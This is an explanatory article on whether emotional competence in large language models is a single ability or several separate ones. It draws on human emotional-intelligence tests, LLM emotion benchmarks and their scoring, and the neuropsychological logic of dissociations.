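# Whether emotional competence in large language models is one ability or several

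## Emotional intelligence and how language models are tested for it

Emotional intelligence (EI) is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions. Psychologists introduced the idea in 1990 to describe differences between people. Since about 2023, researchers have been testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for the same skills. *Introducing AttuneBench*, Pareto's announcement of one such test, cites an estimate that roughly 13% of young adults in the United States use language models for mental health support.

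Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, gave several models a typical message of that kind. In it, a woman took the day off for her wedding anniversary and prepared a candlelit dinner. Her husband came home at ten with no gift, although a week earlier he had reminded a colleague about the birthday of the colleague's wife. She smiled through the meal but felt deeply hurt. OpenAI's GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then turned to communication frameworks and "optional solution menus". Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, pointed out that the evening was painful because her husband had remembered a colleague's wife's birthday but forgotten their own anniversary.

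GPT-5 had identified the hurt, but its reply still seems to miss what the person needed, though some people in her position would want a plan. The model may have understood less than its opening words suggest, or it may have understood well enough but lacked a separate skill of answering. In people, the skills of reading emotions and reasoning about them tend to go together, and psychologists treat them as parts of one broad ability. It is an open question whether the same is true of emotional competence in language models (the same skills in a machine, with no claim that the machine feels anything). One reply cannot settle this question. It requires tests, most of which derive from a theory about people.

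### The ability model and its test

Salovey and Mayer (1990), in *Emotional intelligence*, proposed a set of skills for appraising and expressing emotion, for regulating it, and for using feelings to motivate and plan. In 1997 they sorted the problems that call on these skills into four "branches". They later built a test on the branches with David Caruso, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which its publisher has since revised as the MSCEIT 2. The original has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each branch. Brackett and Salovey (2006), in *Measuring Emotional Intelligence with the Mayer-Salovery-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)*, describe them. One task from each branch gives the flavour:

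- Perceiving emotion: look at a photograph of a face and rate, from one to five, how much of each listed emotion it expresses.
- Using emotion to aid thought: imagine feeling ashamed, then rate how much that feeling resembles "cold", "blue" or "sweet".
- Understanding emotion: choose the word that completes a sentence about what acceptance, joy and warmth combine to form.
- Managing emotion: read a short story about another person and rate how well various courses of action would deal with the emotions in it.

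All of these are problems with better and worse answers, which separates the ability model from the many questionnaires that ask people how emotionally intelligent they are. In *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016) argue that people cannot report this reliably, because someone who does not know what good reasoning about emotions involves will fall back on self-confidence or wishful thinking. Consistent with this, Brackett and Salovey report that MSCEIT scores correlate at only 0.21 and 0.18 with two self-report measures, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Questionnaires are also meant to measure how a person usually behaves, while ability tests are meant to measure the person's best performance. In *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) rule out self-report for language models altogether and build on the ability tradition.

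The original MSCEIT mostly scored answers by how common they were. More than 5,000 people from various parts of the world answered the items, and each later test-taker earned credit in proportion to how many of them had given the same answer. If 71% of the sample saw a moderate amount of sadness in a face, a person who also chose "moderate" gained 0.71 points. A second method used the answers of 21 emotion researchers instead, but this made little difference, as full-test scores under the two methods correlated at 0.91.

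Consensus scoring rules out questions that only very perceptive people can answer, because anyone who sees what most people miss loses credit. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, gave the test to 729 French-speaking Belgians and found the items too easy to distinguish between people at the upper end. On 28 of the 30 picture items, the most common response was that the emotion in question was absent, so people earned top marks largely by reporting that an emotion was absent. The test distinguishes weak from average performers better than good from excellent ones, which would also be a problem in tests of language models based on it.

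### From four branches to three parts

A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. That alone does not make it a good conversationalist, so developers train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between rival answers. This stage, called post-training, shapes much of how the model replies.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several language models an emotion test in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*. Meta's LLaMA, which had no post-training, could not complete it. Alpaca and Vicuna, which other researchers made by training LLaMA on example answers, scored slightly above the human average. Koala, also made from LLaMA, scored well below it. LLaMA may have failed only because it could not follow the instructions, so its failure is weak evidence about what it had learned about emotions.

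For models like these, Lv and colleagues use a scheme with three parts.

Perception is identifying which emotion a person has, whether the person states it or conceals it. In one test item, a wife catches her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend and remarks that he and the ex seem to be chatting so happily that perhaps she should keep out of the way. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

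Cognition is reasoning about emotions: what causes them, what someone will feel, which action suits a situation, and how serious a crisis is. In one test item, 18-year-old Lucy walks in as her brother's classmates are laughing at an old video of her, aged ten, performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet. Nobody in the story names a feeling, so the model has to predict from the situation that Lucy will be embarrassed.

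Interaction means producing replies that help a person in an emotional conversation. The anniversary message is an example, and the model has no list of options to choose from.

*Both Matter (2024)* had earlier proposed a similar scheme, which divided a model's EI into perception, cognition and "expression" and held that expression builds on the other two. Lv and colleagues call their three parts sequential "yet dissociable". The difference matters because if replying well depends on perceiving and reasoning, a model that is poor at those should not excel at replying. Other researchers divide EI differently. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EmoBench-M*, a test with multimodal input, separate basic recognition, the understanding of conversations and the analysis of socially complex emotion, and have no category for the model's own replies. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need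 a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, prefer sensing, explaining, responding and adapting. The three parts are therefore a convenient way to sort tasks, but it takes evidence to show whether they reflect three distinct abilities.

They also fit the four branches only loosely. Perceiving and understanding emotion carry over well enough. Managing emotion is split, with choosing a good course of action from a list placed under cognition and calming someone down placed under interaction. Using emotion to aid thought has no clear counterpart. For a person, it means saving detailed work for a gloomy day, for example, and creative work for a cheerful one. None of the ten tasks that Lv and colleagues set requires anything similar, although they present their test as based on the four-branch model. This omission may matter little, since Mayer and colleagues concede that no separate ability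 for using emotions emerges from MSCEIT scores, and they suspect that people solve those items with their understanding of emotion.

Testing conversation departs further from the theory. The theory includes managing other people's feelings, but live conversation was never one of its branches, and the MSCEIT only has people rate possible actions in a story. Mayer and colleagues caution that, even in people, solving a problem about emotions is different from behaving well, since behaviour also depends on motives, habits and social style, and a test score predicts any single act only weakly. A language model's ability and behaviour could differ too. A multiple-choice question tests the best it can do, whereas a free reply may show what post-training has made it do by default. A gap between the two scores could then come from default behaviour that a different instruction would change.

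### How testers score a model

The simplest scoring method is an answer key. The model picks an option, a program checks it, and the score is the percentage correct. People still have to decide which answers are correct. For their questions about emotional dilemmas, Sabour and colleagues asked four annotators to divide one point among the options in steps of a quarter, and the option with the highest average became the correct answer. The annotators agreed closely (0.852 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, an answer key can't be used to score replies that the model writes itself.

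People are the obvious judges of written replies. They can grade finished replies, or hold the conversation themselves and then grade the replies they received. Pareto favours the participant's own judgement, on the grounds that nobody else knows what that person felt or what kind of response they wanted. Human grading is slow and expensive, and raters use the scale differently, so one may give a seven where another gives a five.

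Many testers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares the replies of other models. Two models answer the same message, and the judge reads both answers against written criteria and picks the better one. After many such contests a formula turns the wins and losses into a rating, as in chess. In the classic Elo system, a player with rating A should beat a player with rating B in this share of games:

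1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A 200-point lead thus means winning about 76% of the time. Lv and colleagues use TrueSkill, which is related to Elo's method but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The current version of EQ-Bench, a test introduced in 2023, uses another related method, the Bradley-Terry model.

Such ratings only show how a model compares with the other models tested, according to a particular judge, so a model can rate highly even if all of them are poor. Judges also have biases, such as favoring long replies and whichever reply comes first. To reduce these biases, Lv and colleagues have their judge compare each pair in both orders, and they mark down long replies.

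### Comparing scores in different units

A percentage and a chess-style rating have no common unit, so researchers convert both to z-scores. A z-score gives a result's distance from the group's average in standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely scores spread:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation

Take three invented models, with a standard deviation of about 8.2 percentage points on the questions and 82 points on the ratings.

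| Model | Questions correct | z | Interaction rating | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | −1.22 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 1,100 | 1.22 |
| C | 60% | 1.22 | 900 | −1.22 |

Model C is best at the questions and worst at conversation, and the z-scores show how large that mismatch is. They also depend on which models are compared, so adding a much weaker fourth model would change every z-score.

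Correlation, written *r*, summarizes the relation between two such columns as one number from −1 to 1. One way to compute it is to multiply each model's two z-scores and average the products. Here the products are 0, 0 and about −1.5, so *r* is −0.5. This means that the models here that do better on the questions tend to do somewhat worse in conversation. If the ratings had been 900, 1,000 and 1,100 in that order, *r* would have been 1.

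With three models, though, a correlation of −0.5 is almost no evidence of a relationship. Randomly shuffling the same three ratings always gives an *r* of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so chance alone produces a correlation at least this strong every time. Studies of language models often compare around ten systems, which is better than three but still few.

### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

The early tests are now dated because the strongest model they covered was GPT-4, from March 2023, and several generations of models have replaced it since. But they established practices that designers of later tests either kept or reacted against.

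Wang and colleagues published their test in July 2023 and kept consensus scoring almost unchanged. Each of the test's 40 stories comes with four emotions, and the test-taker divides ten points among them. In one story, a girl's model aeroplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off, and she then finds a part she could improve. The 541 students who set the standard gave, on average, 3.56 points to "expectant", 3.09 to "excited", 1.78 to "joyful" and 1.57 to "frustrated". The score is the straight-line distance between a test-taker's four numbers and these averages. A model that put all ten points on "frustrated" would score 9.8 on this story. The average student's distance across the whole test was 2.79.

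GPT-4's average of 1.89 converts to 117 on a scale where the human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which put it ahead of 89% of the students. Koala scored lowest, at 83, but the stories that were hard for it matched those that were hard for people more closely than any other model's did. This suggests that a total score can hide how a model arrives at its answers.

Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench followed later in 2023. It had models judge emotions and their intensity in dialogues. According to *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models (2024)*, GPT-4 generated these dialogues.

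Sabour and colleagues designed EmoBench (February 2024) to be harder than older datasets, which they said rewarded stock associations, such as losing something with sadness. They wrote 400 questions in which these associations don't hold. In one, a teacher believes that F stands for "full" and gives it as the highest mark. A student who knows this receives an F. The right answer is pride, but the models tended to choose disappointment. Half the questions test understanding (which emotion, and why) and half test application (what to do or say). GPT-4 scored below the average of the human participants, only months after it had outscored most people on the test by Wang and colleagues. The human samples were small, with twelve people for each combination of language and task, but the contrast between the two results shows how much "human level" depends on the choice of questions.

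In English, GPT-4 answered 59.75% of the understanding questions and 75.5% of the application questions correctly. Sabour and colleagues attribute the gap to the test's design. An understanding question counts as correct only if the model identifies both the emotion and its cause, so random guessing scores 2.6% on understanding and 24% on application. Because the two tests are not equally difficult, comparing their raw percentages cannot show that one ability is stronger than the other.

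All three tests asked for numbers or choices, so they did not measure how a model writes to an unhappy person, and the reply to the anniversary message would not have affected its scores. The third version of EQ-Bench instead has models role-play conflicts over many turns, and an LLM judge compares what they write.

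## What it means for emotional abilities to be integrated

A test that includes written replies lets researchers check whether models that answer questions about emotions well also reply well. Even if they do, the two abilities may be integrated in one sense but not in another, because integration can mean at least four things.

### Four senses of integration

Two abilities vary together across systems when models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. Psychologists mostly mean this kind of correlation when they describe human emotional intelligence as one broad ability. Suppose a rich developer buys two excellent data sets, one for recognising emotions and one for comforting people, while a poor developer buys cheap versions of both. The rich developer's model will do better at both tasks. But more training in recognition might not change how either model comforts people,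 because the two skills came from separate data.

Two abilities change together under training if training a model in one also improves the other. Researchers can test this by training a model in one ability only and measuring both before and after. They also need a control, which can be a second copy of the model trained on unrelated material. A model with no post-training, like the LLaMA that Wang and colleagues tested, may fail an emotion test because it cannot follow the instructions. Training it on example answers about cookery could then raise its scores for both recognising emotions and replying to people, even if it handles emotions in entirely separate ways in the two tasks. If the control improves just as much as the model trained in the emotional ability, the gain has nothing to do with emotional ability.

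Two abilities share an internal mechanism when they depend on the same parts of the network, so that disabling those parts harms both (neuropsychologists draw similar inferences from brain damage). Even when two abilities share a mechanism within each model, the model that is better at one can be worse at the other. For example, two models might each form an internal representation of a person's hurt and use it both to pick "hurt" from a list and to write a reply. If one developer rewarded long lists of advice in post-training and the other rewarded short, warm answers, the advice-giving model might be slightly better at recognising hurt but much worse at replying to it.

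In one sense, emotional abilities are integrated when what the model has worked out about a person affects the reply it then writes. This can happen even when the abilities share no parts. In a chatbot made of two separate networks, for example, one network could label the emotion in a message and pass the label to the other, which uses it to write every reply. To test for this kind of integration, researchers can edit a message to change what the person feels and see whether the reply changes to match. In the anniversary message, they could delete the detail about the colleague's wife. If GPT-5 still offered the same options, its reading of the woman's hurt probably had little effect on its advice.

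### From differences between people to a single mind

Almost all the evidence on the structure of human intelligence comes from differences between people. Psychologists have often used it to infer how each person's mind is organised, which moves from the first sense of integration towards the others. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) tested whether that inference is safe. In the study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 performed nine tasks of perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory on about 100 days over roughly six months. This gave two sets of correlations, one across people and one across days for each person.

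Test scores compared across people showed a clear general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation among many tests. Within one person over time, this factor was much weaker, and the pattern of correlations differed from person to person. One likely reason is that some causes of differences between people do not vary within a person. Genes, for example, can make one person better than another at many tasks, but they do not change from day to day. Size and training data may play a similar role for language models. They can raise many of one model's scores relative to another's, but they are fixed once a model is finished, so a correlation across models is weak evidence about what happens inside any of them.

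The nine tasks did not involve emotions, and the effects of good and bad days differ from those of training. However, the speed tasks' correlation with the speed scale of a standard paper-and-pencil intelligence test fell from 0.58 before the months of practice to 0.28 afterwards. People had apparently become good at these particular tasks in a way that had less to do with the broader ability. A model trained on questions resembling those in an emotion test could improve just as narrowly.

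### How unified human emotional intelligence is

The comparison with people assumes that human emotional intelligence is unified, at least in the sense that its parts vary together. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent check, in which 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada, chosen to match census figures, took the revised test. The test has 83 scored items of 12 types. The branch for using emotion is now called "connecting emotions" and includes tasks such as describing an emotion by its bodily sensations. Expert scoring has replaced consensus scoring. Eight psychologists with manuals of research findings decided the right answers together, and the team dropped items on which they could not agree.

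The team then compared several factor models. A factor is a hypothetical dimension that would explain why people who get some items right tend to get certain others right. The analyst specifies which items depend on which factors, and software works out what correlations between items this would produce and how far they are from the real ones. The comparative fit index (CFI) expresses the result as a single number:

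CFI = 1 − (χ² of the model − its df) / (χ² of the baseline − its df)

Here χ² measures the mismatch, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the mismatch expected by chance if the model were correct. The baseline model assumes that the items are all uncorrelated. A CFI of 0.870 means that the model removes 87% of the baseline's mismatch beyond chance. By the usual guidelines, a CFI above 0.90 is adequate and one above 0.95 is excellent (Simonet, Miller and colleagues, 2021, *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*).

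A model with a single EI factor had a fit of 0.870, below the 0.92 threshold that Mayer and colleagues had set in advance. A model with four factors, one for each branch, had a fit of 0.933. The four-factor model has only six more parameters (the correlations between the factors), and they reduce the excess mismatch from about 6,756 to 3,475.

The case against a single factor is less decisive than this suggests. The single-factor model had an RMSEA, another common index of fit, of 0.026, where lower is better and the team required a value below 0.06. In a pilot with 523 people and a longer set of items, it also had a CFI of 0.924, and Mayer and colleagues remark that removing one item from the final version would nearly make it fit. They also tried a hierarchical model, in which an overall EI factor explains the correlations among the four branches. It fitted about as well as the four-factor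 model, with a CFI of 0.932. The results are therefore consistent with describing EI either as four related abilities or as one ability with four branches.

The correlations between the four factors are more informative than the choice of model. Understanding and managing emotions correlate at 0.91, so they are almost the same ability as measured on this test. Connecting emotions is also closely related to both, with correlations among the three ranging from 0.77 to 0.91. Perceiving emotions correlates with the others at only 0.52 to 0.57. Broad abilities such as verbal and spatial intelligence correlate with each other at about 0.60 on average, and Mayer and colleagues had expected the parts of EI to correlate at least that strongly. They suggest that perceiving emotions may be a separate broad ability, but want evidence from other tests first.

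If this is right, people already show some separation between perception and cognition. But the MSCEIT 2 tests perception with faces, videos and sketches of posture, while its questions on understanding are mostly verbal. Part of the separation may therefore come from the difference between visual and verbal material. When a language model has to find a concealed emotion in a written story, perceiving the emotion and understanding it both depend on reading, so we might expect the two skills to correlate more closely than they do in people.

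The way people answer can also create or hide factors. The original MSCEIT used rating scales on three of its four branches, and some people habitually choose high or low numbers whatever the question, which makes items with the same format correlate even when they test different things. For this reason, the revised test relies mostly on multiple choice and ranking. Even so, the face items in the pilot split into two groups, according to whether the emotion was present or absent, and the team had to adjust the scores. The same problem arises with language models if researchers test perception and cognition with multiple choice but use an LLM judge to score interaction.

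### The Geneva test and general intelligence

The Geneva Emotional Competence Test, which covers emotions at work, gives a more divided picture. It measures four skills:

- Recognition: watch short clips of actors speaking a made-up language and name the emotion.
- Understanding: read about a situation and choose the emotion that the person is likely to feel.
- Regulation: choose two of four thoughts or actions in response to one's own fear, anger or sadness.
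- Management: choose one of five ways to deal with another person's emotion.

Simonet and colleagues gave the test to 821 students at an American university, along with nine puzzles from Raven's matrices, in which people find the missing piece of an abstract pattern. They included the puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Besides the kinds of model that Mayer and colleagues used, they tested a bifactor model, in which each group of items depends directly on both a general factor and a factor specific to its own skill.

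| Model | CFI, MSCEIT 2 (Mayer and colleagues) | CFI, Geneva test with puzzles (Simonet and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.870 | 0.599 |
| Separate but correlated factors | 0.933 (four) | 1.00 (five) |
| Hierarchical | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| Bifactor | not reported | 0.996 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, since the Geneva analysis includes the puzzles and combines items into small groups before fitting the models. A single factor fits poorly in the Geneva analysis, largely because of regulation. Recognition, understanding and management correlate with one another at 0.34 or 0.35, but regulation correlates with recognition and understanding at about zero, and with management at 0.15. In the bifactor model, the general factor accounts for between half and two-thirds of the shared variation within each of the other three skills, but almost none within regulation.

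Simonet and colleagues suggest that the regulation items may have led people to report what they would do rather than what they knew to be best. More anxious and moody people scored lower on these items, which fits this explanation. But *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* (Völker, 2020) reports that the management items also ask for a person's typical response, yet correlate well enough with the rest of the test. Managing one's own feelings may be a different skill from dealing with other people's. This exception matters little for language models, because none of the three parts of emotional competence involves calming oneself.

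A bigger problem for the idea of a distinct emotional ability is that the three remaining skills correlate with the pattern puzzles, which contain no emotions, nearly as strongly as with one another, at 0.26 to 0.33. The general factor in this analysis is therefore probably closer to general reasoning, which people use in emotional tasks as well as others. If so, a positive correlation between two emotional tests is only weak evidence for a unified EI unless it exceeds what general intelligence would produce. The same caution applies to language models, whose scores on all sorts of benchmarks may rise together.

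General intelligence also includes knowledge, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence and measure with tests such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Völker gave 188 German students the Geneva test and six tests of fluid and crystallised ability. EI correlated with both, but more strongly with crystallised ability. In one analysis, recognising and understanding emotions grouped with general knowledge and word meaning. Her sample was small and mostly female, but *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) reported something similar in 227 adults aged 30 to 60. Four tests of emotion recognition correlated with one another and with crystallised intelligence, but not with how well people felt they functioned socially.

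This may help explain why language models can do well on such tests. If much of a person's score reflects what they have learned about emotions and the words for them, a system trained on an enormous amount of text starts with an advantage. It would still be unclear how well the system uses that knowledge when someone in distress writes to it.

### Knowing what would help and doing it

Human tests of EI don't settle this last question either. The MSCEIT 2, like the original, tests managing emotions only by having people judge possible responses to a scene. They don't have to calm an angry colleague or think of something to say to a friend. Managing emotions in this sense and understanding them both count as cognition in the three-part scheme, so their correlation of 0.91 is between two kinds of reasoning and is not evidence about interaction.

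Researchers need evidence from outside the test to learn whether people who reason well about emotions also behave well. *Emotional intelligence and social interaction* (Lopes, Brackett and colleagues, 2004) reports two studies of this question. In the first, the researchers asked 118 American college students, and two friends of each, about the quality of the students' interactions. Students with higher MSCEIT scores for managing emotions tended to have better interactions with friends. In the second, 103 German students kept diaries of their social life. Those with higher scores reported better interactions with people of the opposite sex and felt they made the impression they wanted on them. The main results in both studies held after the researchers controlled for personality.

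Like personality, intelligence is a rival explanation, since cleverer students might both score higher and get on better with people. Lopes, Salovey and colleagues (2005), in *Emotion Regulation Abilities and the Quality of Social Interaction*, also controlled for verbal and fluid intelligence. Among the 76 students, peers were still more likely to name those with higher scores as sensitive and helpful. This is better evidence than the diaries because the people judging the students were those who interacted with them.

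*Emotion regulation and the quality of social interaction* (Lopes, Nezlek and colleagues, 2011) reports three studies in Germany, Spain and the United States that used a test of how well people judge ways to handle emotional situations. High scorers had less conflict with others, but the link with positive aspects of relationships, such as support and companionship, was weaker and less consistent. Knowing which response is effective may do more to prevent quarrels than to make someone good company. A language model could have the same profile, rarely upsetting people but not comforting them much either.

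Friends' ratings and diaries measure behaviour only indirectly. When researchers measured social competence in real time, MSCEIT scores predicted it among men but not among women. *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, a review, calls ability tests "valid, albeit weak, predictors" of outcomes such as job performance and job satisfaction. It also says that these tests predict typical behaviour less well than questionnaires do, because they measure people at their best.

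*Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure how accurately people read one another. A researcher films someone in conversation, and that person then watches the recording and reports what they were thinking and feeling at various points. Other people watch the same recording and guess what the person reported, and coders compare the guesses with the reports. This is closer to real life than naming the emotion in a posed photograph, and accuracy depends more on what the person says than on facial expressions or gestures. In the few studies that also gave people common tests of reading nonverbal cues, their scores on those tests were unrelated to their accuracy on this task.

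Hodges and colleagues argue that accuracy of this kind does not make people kind or helpful. Someone can use an accurate reading of another person to comfort them, sell them something or hurt them, depending on the reader's aims. However, *The Association Between Emotional Expressions and Empathic Accuracy* cites research linking poor accuracy to less responsive behaviour in conversation and worse results in therapy. The two positions are compatible if accuracy is useful for helping people but not enough on its own. In a language model, post-training could partly play the role that motives play in a person, because it shapes what the model does with an emotion it has recognised.

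*The Impact of Interpersonal Accuracy on Behavioral Outcomes*, a review, found no specific behaviour that goes with reading people accurately, and suggests that accurate people are better at adapting to what the other person expects. If so, a warm tone is poor evidence that someone has read a situation well. Better evidence would be that they speak differently to a friend who wants advice and a friend who wants to be left alone. This is integration in the sense that one ability informs another within a reply, and researchers can test for it in models by varying the person while keeping the problem the same.

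### Whether judging people is one skill

Perceiving emotions is one of a wider set of skills that psychologists call interpersonal accuracy, which also includes judging personality and detecting lies. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* gives reasons to expect that someone good at one of these skills would be good at another, since reading emotions and judging personality both require noticing subtle cues and working out what they mean.

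Different tests of how well people read others correlate only weakly. The average correlation is 0.19, across 622 correlations between pairs of tests from 103 samples totaling 13,683 people. Tests that cover similar subjects with similar methods correlate more strongly, which suggests that reading people involves clusters of related skills rather than a single talent.

The figure of 0.19 looks tiny beside the correlations between factors in the MSCEIT 2, but the two are not on the same footing. Random error in a test pulls its correlations towards zero, and factor models remove that error while ordinary test scores include it. The reliability of a score, from 0 to 1, indicates how free of such error it is, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

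corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the data from Simonet and colleagues, recognition and understanding correlate at 0.34, with reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.55. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.56. A similar correction would also raise 0.19, but probably not close to 0.91.

### A fair human standard

A human-like correlation between perception and cognition would be moderate and positive, around 0.5 or 0.6 after correction for error. A correlation below the 0.91 found between understanding and managing emotions would not be a fair reason to call models fragmented, since both of those abilities are cognition. A clearly negative correlation would depart from the human pattern, because people who are better at recognising other people's emotions also tend to be better at understanding them.

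The human standard for interaction is much vaguer. People who score well on EI tests seem to get on somewhat better with others, but none of these studies graded people's written replies to a stranger in distress, as testers do with language models. Plenty of people might also reason well about emotions but reply badly, so a model that does this may be less unusual than it looks. The most direct test would be to give people and models the same messages and questions, and have the same judges grade the replies without knowing who wrote them.

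Even then, leading language models may score close together, whereas the 3,000 people who took the MSCEIT 2 ranged widely in age, education and ability. A narrow spread of scores, known as range restriction, can weaken a test's correlations with other measures. This also happens in human studies. When Mayer and colleagues compared the old and new versions of their test, 93% of their 221 volunteers had been to college. The scores were less spread out than in the general population, so the team corrected the correlations. Doing the same for language models would be harder, because there is no agreed population of models from which to take the normal spread.

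## What counts as a dissociation

Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is strong and another is weak in the same person. Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage, have argued since the 1950s about what to conclude from such patterns. Most of their arguments also apply to language models.

### Single and double dissociations

A single dissociation, in which someone does well on one task and badly on another, can mislead because the second task may just be harder. Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* uses the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. The brain need not have separate systems for the two kinds of word, since rare words may just be harder to read. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives a simpler example of someone with a damaged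 knee, who may walk normally but run badly although both depend on the knee. Similarly, a model that names emotions well but writes poor replies may have one ability that is good enough for naming but too weak for writing.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that a second patient with the opposite pattern would be better evidence. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, illustrates this with two memory patients. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory requires everything short-term memory does and more. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. Shallice, on first hearing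 about KF, said this was theoretically impossible. The case persuaded psychologists that information can enter long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

A language model resembling KF would identify emotions badly but reply well, which would count against the idea that replying builds on perception.

Even two opposite patterns can be misleading, as these invented scores show.

| Model | Questions correct | Good replies |
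|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 70% |
| E | 40% | 60% |
| E, alternative result | 40% | 80% |

Model D does better on the questions than on the replies, and model E does the reverse, but D beats E on both tests. A single ability could produce this pattern if question scores rise steeply with ability and reply scores rise slowly. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes two imaginary patients who seem to have opposite deficits for this reason, one with 75% of some mental resource left and the other with 30%.

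With the alternative result for E, the scores cross over: D is better at the questions and E is better at replying. No single ability that helps with both tasks can explain this, because D would need more of it than E to do better on the questions and less of it to do worse on the replies. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short formal proof of this. Shallice therefore recommended comparing patients with each other on each task, and the term "double dissociation" is best kept for a crossover. Comparing language models in this way is also practical because each comparison stays within one test, so it doesn't matter that one test gives percentages and the other gives chess-style ratings.

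### Why a crossover does not prove separate modules

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. They proposed looking for a "reversed association", in which performance on two tasks rises together across some conditions but moves in opposite directions across others. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* argues in response that a reversed association is needed only when researchers don't know whether a higher score means better performance. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, likewise find that a crossover, in which one score rises as the other falls, is enough to reject a single process if more of the process always improves both scores.

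That condition could fail for language models. If a developer trains a model on more and more examples of practical advice, its score for choosing good actions might go from 60 to 70 to 80, while its score for replies goes from 60 to 75 and then drops to 50 because advice has replaced sympathy in them. The last two versions cross over, and the three together even form a reversed association, although the developer has changed only the number of advice examples.

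Other crossovers come from a single system that has gone wrong in two ways. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a small neural network to form the past tense of English verbs, both regular ("liked") and irregular. The intact network got everything right. They then trained it again under two different handicaps:

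| Handicap during training | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often inaudible | 38% | 97% |

This is a clear crossover, even though the same network handles both kinds of verb. It is the closest parallel to language models in this literature, because two chatbots usually differ in their training rather than in damage. If one developer's training examples rarely include comforting replies and another's rarely include questions about emotions, the first model could be better at answering those questions and the second at comforting, even if neither has separate modules for the two skills.

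Random damage can have the same effect. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words after damaging a reading network with no separable components. Malharin and colleagues repeated this with a simpler network. They made 100 copies from ten trained networks and randomly deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections from spelling to meaning. Most copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. A neuropsychologist who saw one of each might conclude that the brain stores the two kinds of word separately. The demonstration is weaker than McClelland and Lupyan's because it compares each network's errors on the two kinds of word, as in the misleading comparison of D with E, and does not require a crossover.

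Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate modules, but only as one of several explanations that have to be weighed against each other. For models, one way to weigh them is to look inside the network. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) did this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* and found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models.

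### Brain damage and the MSCEIT

In *Lesion Mapping the Four-Factor Structure of Emotional Intelligence*, Operskalski, Paul and colleagues (2015) applied this logic to the original MSCEIT. They tested 130 American Vietnam War veterans with penetrating head injuries. For each point in the brain, they compared the scores of men with damage there to those of men with damage elsewhere.

Damage to the left temporal pole and the left insula, among other regions, was associated with low scores for both perceiving and managing emotions. Damage to the left fusiform gyrus was associated with low scores for perceiving only, and damage to the right orbitofrontal cortex with low scores for managing only. Half of the area linked to at least one of the skills was linked to both (a Jaccard index of 0.50). Operskalski and colleagues describe the two skills as separable but related, which fits the correlation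 of 0.60 between them in the same men.

The separation may be smaller than it looks on the map. A region can pass the threshold for statistical significance on one skill and narrowly miss it on the other, which doesn't show that the region matters more for the first skill. As with the MSCEIT 2, some of the separation may also come from the visual material, since the fusiform gyrus helps people recognise what they see.

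No brain region stood out for using or understanding emotions. Operskalski and colleagues say they cannot interpret this result, because their method misses abilities that depend on large areas of the brain or on regions that few of the men had injured. The same caution applies when a study finds no link between two abilities in language models, particularly if its test could easily have missed a link.

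### Two kinds of empathy

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) from affective empathy (sharing or being moved by the feeling). According to the review *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population*, people with psychopathy have difficulty with affective but not cognitive empathy, and the reverse is true of autistic people. That would be a double dissociation between groups, though the claim is a very broad generalisation about both.

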